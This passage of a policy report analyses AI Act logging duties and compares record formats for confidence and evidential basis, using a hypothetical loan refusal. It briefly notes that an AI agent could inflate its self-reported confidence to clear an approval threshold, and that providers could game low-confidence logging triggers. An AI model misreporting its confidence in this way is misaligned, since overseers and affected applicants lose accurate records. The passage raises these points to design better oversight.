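| A field in a technical standard | CEN and CENELEC, or ISO and IEC | Voluntary, with a presumption of conformity for those who follow a harmonised standard | 2028 or later | The current drafts are nearly finished |
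| Supervisory guidance | Bodies such as the European Banking Authority | Fairly strong in the EU, weak in the US | Within about a year | It covers one industry |
| Amending the AI Act | European Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | Fully binding | 2028 or later | It is slow and politically difficult |
| Calibration reports only | European Commission, by amending Annex IV | Fully binding | December 2027 | They do not describe single outputs |

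Guidelines could build on the oversight duty in Article 14 as well as the logging duty in Article 12. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) accepts that a bare log may satisfy part of Article 12 but calls Article 14 "the stronger anchor" for a fuller record. It argues that a record is no evidence of effective oversight if it can't be used to answer the question in dispute. For Applicant B, that question might be whether the loan officer could have known the income was a guess. The Commission could reasonably advise providers to log any range or warning they show to staff. It would be much harder to read Article 14 as requiring a provider to calculate a range in the first place.

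Guidelines would also help because engineers read Article 12 differently. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes a tool that looks for gaps in compliance, treats six log fields as mandatory, none of them for confidence: the system's ID, the time, the input reference, the output, the operator's ID and risk flags. Sato (2026), in *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems*, proposes a format with a compulsory confidence figure and presents it as the way to satisfy the same article. The Act contains neither set of fields.

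A new field would probably have to wait for the first revision of the logging standards. The international draft has reached its final vote, when standards bodies normally make only editorial changes. The comment period on the European draft ended in August 2026, according to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026). If the European standards are late or inadequate, Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" instead. A provider that didn't follow these would have to show that its own solution was at least as good, so a confidence field in them would be nearly compulsory.

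Banking supervisors could act without waiting for any of this. EU banks must make every effort to comply with the European Banking Authority's guidelines, which already call for traceable inputs in automated lending. A field for the source of each input would be a small addition. In the US it would be a reversal, because in 2026 the banking agencies cut their guidance on model uncertainty and made it harder for examiners to criticise missing paperwork.

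The original Act took more than three years. The July 2026 amendment took less than eight months from proposal to adoption, but it mainly delayed existing duties, which is easier to agree on than creating a new one.

Requiring calibration reports would take less political effort. Article 11 allows the Commission to update the documentation list in Annex IV by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament and the Council can block. The Commission has no such power over Article 12. An updated list could require a provider to report, for example, that 80% of the incomes its payslip reader marked as 0.9 confident were right. That would help a bank choose between suppliers. But the provider could test only on complete payslips, and the report would not show that Applicant B's payslip was incomplete.

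### Published record formats

A rule could borrow from several published formats. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* sets out Solozobov's Decision Event Schema for single decisions. It also reviews a clinical audit format that Joseph published in 2023, which extends FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026) presents a protocol that keeps separate records of a decision, the instruction that followed, its execution and its effect.

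Two internet drafts, Sato's and Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* (2026), cover AI agents. Both are working documents that expire after six months, and the body that sets internet standards has not endorsed either. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, proposes a schema for work that people and AI do together.

| Format | Fields for confidence | Fields for evidential basis |
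|---|---|---|
| Decision Event Schema | `confidence_score` and `confidence_components`, under `decision_quality_indicators`; `confidence`, under `model_inference` | `inputs`, with the source and version of each; `data_quality`, with completeness, age and known issues |
| Clinical audit format | Confidence score beside the output | None in Solozobov's description |
| AIREP | None | `basis`, meaning the policy applied, and references to evidence |
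| Agent Audit Trail | Optional `confidence` | Optional `reasoning_hash`, `policy_ref` and `input_hash` |
| Intent Declaration Primitive | Compulsory `confidence_level` | Compulsory `reasoning_basis`, with a type and a description |
| Interaction-trace schema | None listed | "Grounding signals" |

The Decision Event Schema comes closest to covering both how confident an output was and what it rested on. Its `known_issues` field could hold "income inferred from job title", for instance. But confidence is not one of the ten required fields, so a bank could use the schema for every loan and never record it.

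Some of the other fields would be less useful for Applicant B than they seem. AIREP's `basis` field could truthfully contain "refuse above 0.25", which is a policy and not evidence about the applicant. Sato's types of reasoning, which include "inference" and "rule-based", describe how an agent chose its action, so an agent that applied the bank's cut-off to a guessed income could correctly choose "rule-based". Sharif's format protects privacy by storing fingerprints instead of raw inputs and reasoning, so the log itself would not show that the income was missing from the payslip.

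Sato's confidence figure expresses how confident the agent is that an action is "appropriate", which nobody can later mark right or wrong without a definition of appropriate. Sato's earlier version describes the figure as self-reported and not independently verified, yet gives a sample policy under which an agent can close a booking only if its confidence is at least 0.8. Anyone who wanted the agent to close more bookings would have a reason to make it report at least 0.8. The June 2026 version lists inflated confidence as a security risk and adds a warning for when an agent's stated confidence systematically differs from its results.

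### What tests of the formats found

Most of the testing checks whether records are complete, secure and quick to write. Joseph's format detected almost all tampering, according to Solozobov. Abak reports that all 54 commands in AIREP's own release test succeeded, and that an outside developer's checker gave the expected result in 17 of 18 cases. Abak also warns that someone with a valid signing key can sign a false report.

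Solozobov estimated the Decision Event Schema's speed from other systems' published results and has not yet measured it. In a later paper-based assessment, *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) found that five of the schema's six groups of fields would fill automatically in a system that only follows fixed rules. None would in a system of AI agents that delegate work to each other, where decisions are hardest to reconstruct.

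In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested whether logs survive breakdowns. The software approves or blocks AI agents' actions, and it saved each decision to a log before releasing it. Shaw crashed, froze or disconnected parts of the system in 70 runs with 155,946 requests, and no released decision was missing from the log. When Shaw let the database confirm entries before they were safely on disk, seven decisions disappeared in crashes, and the damaged logs still passed their integrity checks. A rule should therefore require systems to save the record before acting on the output.

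That makes a system slower. Shaw's software could handle about 58 decisions a second for each customer. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) found that waiting for the disk cut another system from about 27,000 requests a second to 242. Even at Shaw's speed, a bank could process a million loan decisions in under five hours, so the delay is a problem for high-frequency traders but not for lenders.

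Setting up a basic log can also take little work. A company described in *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) spent about 32 person-hours installing one for its language-model software. The log met Article 12 only partly, because it recorded which organisation had used the system but not which person. None of these tests measured whether confidence fields help auditors find more errors.

### Choosing the fields

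A rule first needs a scope. It could sensibly cover decisions that significantly affect a person, such as those in Annex III of the AI Act, and any AI-generated input to those decisions. If inputs weren't covered, a bank could argue that the payslip reader was a separate system and leave its guess out of the record. For an agent that takes hundreds of steps, the rule could cover the final output and any action with outside effects, such as a payment.

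Each confidence figure should refer to a claim that someone could later check. For Applicant B, "0.65 confident" could mean that the applicant will default, that the income is right to within €50, or that the bank would still put the applicant above 0.25 if it had full information. Only the last is consistent with the bank's range. The record should also include any threshold the system applied. Solozobov gives the example of a transaction that scores 0.72 and is not reviewed because the threshold is 0.75. If the transaction proves fraudulent, an investigator needs both numbers to judge whether the score was too low or the threshold too high.

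A number is better than a grade for recording confidence, because an auditor can sort numbers into grades later but can't recover a number from a grade such as "moderate". For evidence, labels such as "inferred" are clearer, because few people would understand an income recorded as "0.6 verified".

The record should state how the system produced each figure and which version produced it, since a tested range and a language model's own "95%" deserve very different levels of trust. It should also refer to the report of the latest calibration test, so that an auditor can find the result, the number of cases and the groups they covered without the bank copying all of it into every record. The Decision Event Schema has a field for the date of the last calibration, but a recent date doesn't show that the system passed.

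A more ambitious rule could require the record to show which source or step caused the output. Mahale shows why this would be premature for AI agents. In one simple model, an agent looks something up, and a later step copies the finding nine times in ten and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of the finding and the later step's result. When the later step reverses the finding, any change to the finding is cancelled out in the average. The lookup then seems to have had no effect, even though it contributed directly to the outcome. Telling such cases apart would require storing the random numbers used in each step. Mahale has published a plan to test the approach on a live system but has not yet run the test.

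A record of human review needs to include who the reviewer was, when they reviewed the output, what their screen showed and what they decided. Existing lists tend to leave out what the screen showed. For example, a security standard quoted in *Agentic process evidence* (2026) requires logs of certain important actions to include the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the outcome. The Decision Event Schema always requires an entry for whether a person overrode the output, but "no" could mean that a reviewer agreed or that nobody looked.

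Outcomes are known only later, so they need a separate entry. Solozobov solves this by sealing the original record and adding a linked one, which prevents anyone from changing the old confidence figure to look more accurate once the result is known.

Finally, a rule should let providers enter "not estimated" if they give a reason. If every record had to contain a number, some providers would make one up. A "not estimated" entry would also show when a provider had switched its calculation off. AIREP has separate results for "missing" and "not evaluated", and neither counts as a pass. A confidence field could work the same way, with a short list of acceptable reasons, such as having no cases with known answers. An auditor could then count how often a provider used each reason and challenge any that appeared in nearly every record.

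### A record for Applicant B

With these fields, the bank's record of the second refusal might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Application 40123, refused on 14 March 2028 at 09:21:52 |
| Claim | The applicant would default within 12 months of receiving the loan |
| Estimated probability | 0.31 (cut-off 0.25) |
| Plausible range | 0.12 to 0.58, with 90% coverage |
| Method | Credit model 3.2; range calculated from the income range below |
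| Calibration of the estimate | Passed the latest test on loans scored below 0.25. Above 0.25: not estimated, because the bank refuses those applicants |
| Credit history | From a credit bureau; verified |
| Monthly income | €2,450; inferred |
| Source of income | Wage-table entry for "warehouse supervisor"; payslip incomplete |
| Income range | €1,550 to €3,350, with 90% coverage on complete payslips. Coverage on incomplete payslips: not estimated, because the bank has no confirmed incomes for them |
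| Reader's stated confidence | 0.95 that the income is right to within €50; uncorrected |
| What would narrow the range | Complete payslip, or a call to the employer |
| Human review | Required, because the range crosses the cut-off; none took place |
| Linked record, 3 April 2028 | Complete payslip shows €2,900; new estimate 0.20 |

An examiner could see from this record that the bank had refused someone based on a guess and skipped its own review. The two "not estimated" entries also show that the bank's tests did not cover applicants like this one. The linked record is evidence against the payslip reader's stated confidence, since the income was wrong by €450, but it supports the income range, which contained the true figure.

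### Every output or only some?

Regulators could limit the burden by requiring this record only when confidence is low or the stakes are high. Solozobov's schema works roughly this way, with minimal records for routine decisions and fuller ones for decisions that are risky or fall below a confidence threshold.

A rule that required records only for low-confidence outputs would hide the most dangerous errors, those made with high confidence. Suppose a bank's software reads 1,000 payslips. It reports 0.95 confidence for 900 of them and is right about 810. It reports 0.60 for the other 100 and is right about 60. If the bank records only readings below 0.80, the auditor sees 100 readings, 60% of them right, and concludes that the software is perfectly calibrated. The records omit the 90 errors among the high-confidence readings, twice as many as 0.95 confidence implies. The software would also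 have to calculate confidence for every payslip to decide which ones to record, and a provider could reduce its paperwork by raising its confidence figures.

A trigger based on stakes is harder to manipulate, but it can also select the wrong cases. If the bank kept full records only for refusals, it would have no confidence figures for the loans it granted, and it can normally observe defaults only on those loans.

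A mixed rule avoids most of these problems. The confidence figures and marks take up so little space that the bank can store them for every decision. The expensive or intrusive parts, such as keeping payslips for years, can depend on a trigger. For lending, the rule might read:

> For every decision to grant or refuse credit, the system shall record its output, any threshold it applied, and its confidence in a stated claim, with the method, the version and a reference to the latest calibration test. If it has no confidence figure, it shall record why. It shall mark each input as verified, unverified or inferred, and save the record before anyone acts on the decision. For every refusal, every decision with an inferred input and a random sample of the rest, the lender shall also keep the source documents and a record of any human review. The lender shall add later outcomes in linked records,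 and keep all records long enough to test calibration.

The random sample lets auditors check the source documents for cases that looked routine. A technical standard could set the sample's size and define "verified", since a phone call to an employer may be enough for a small loan but not for a mortgage.
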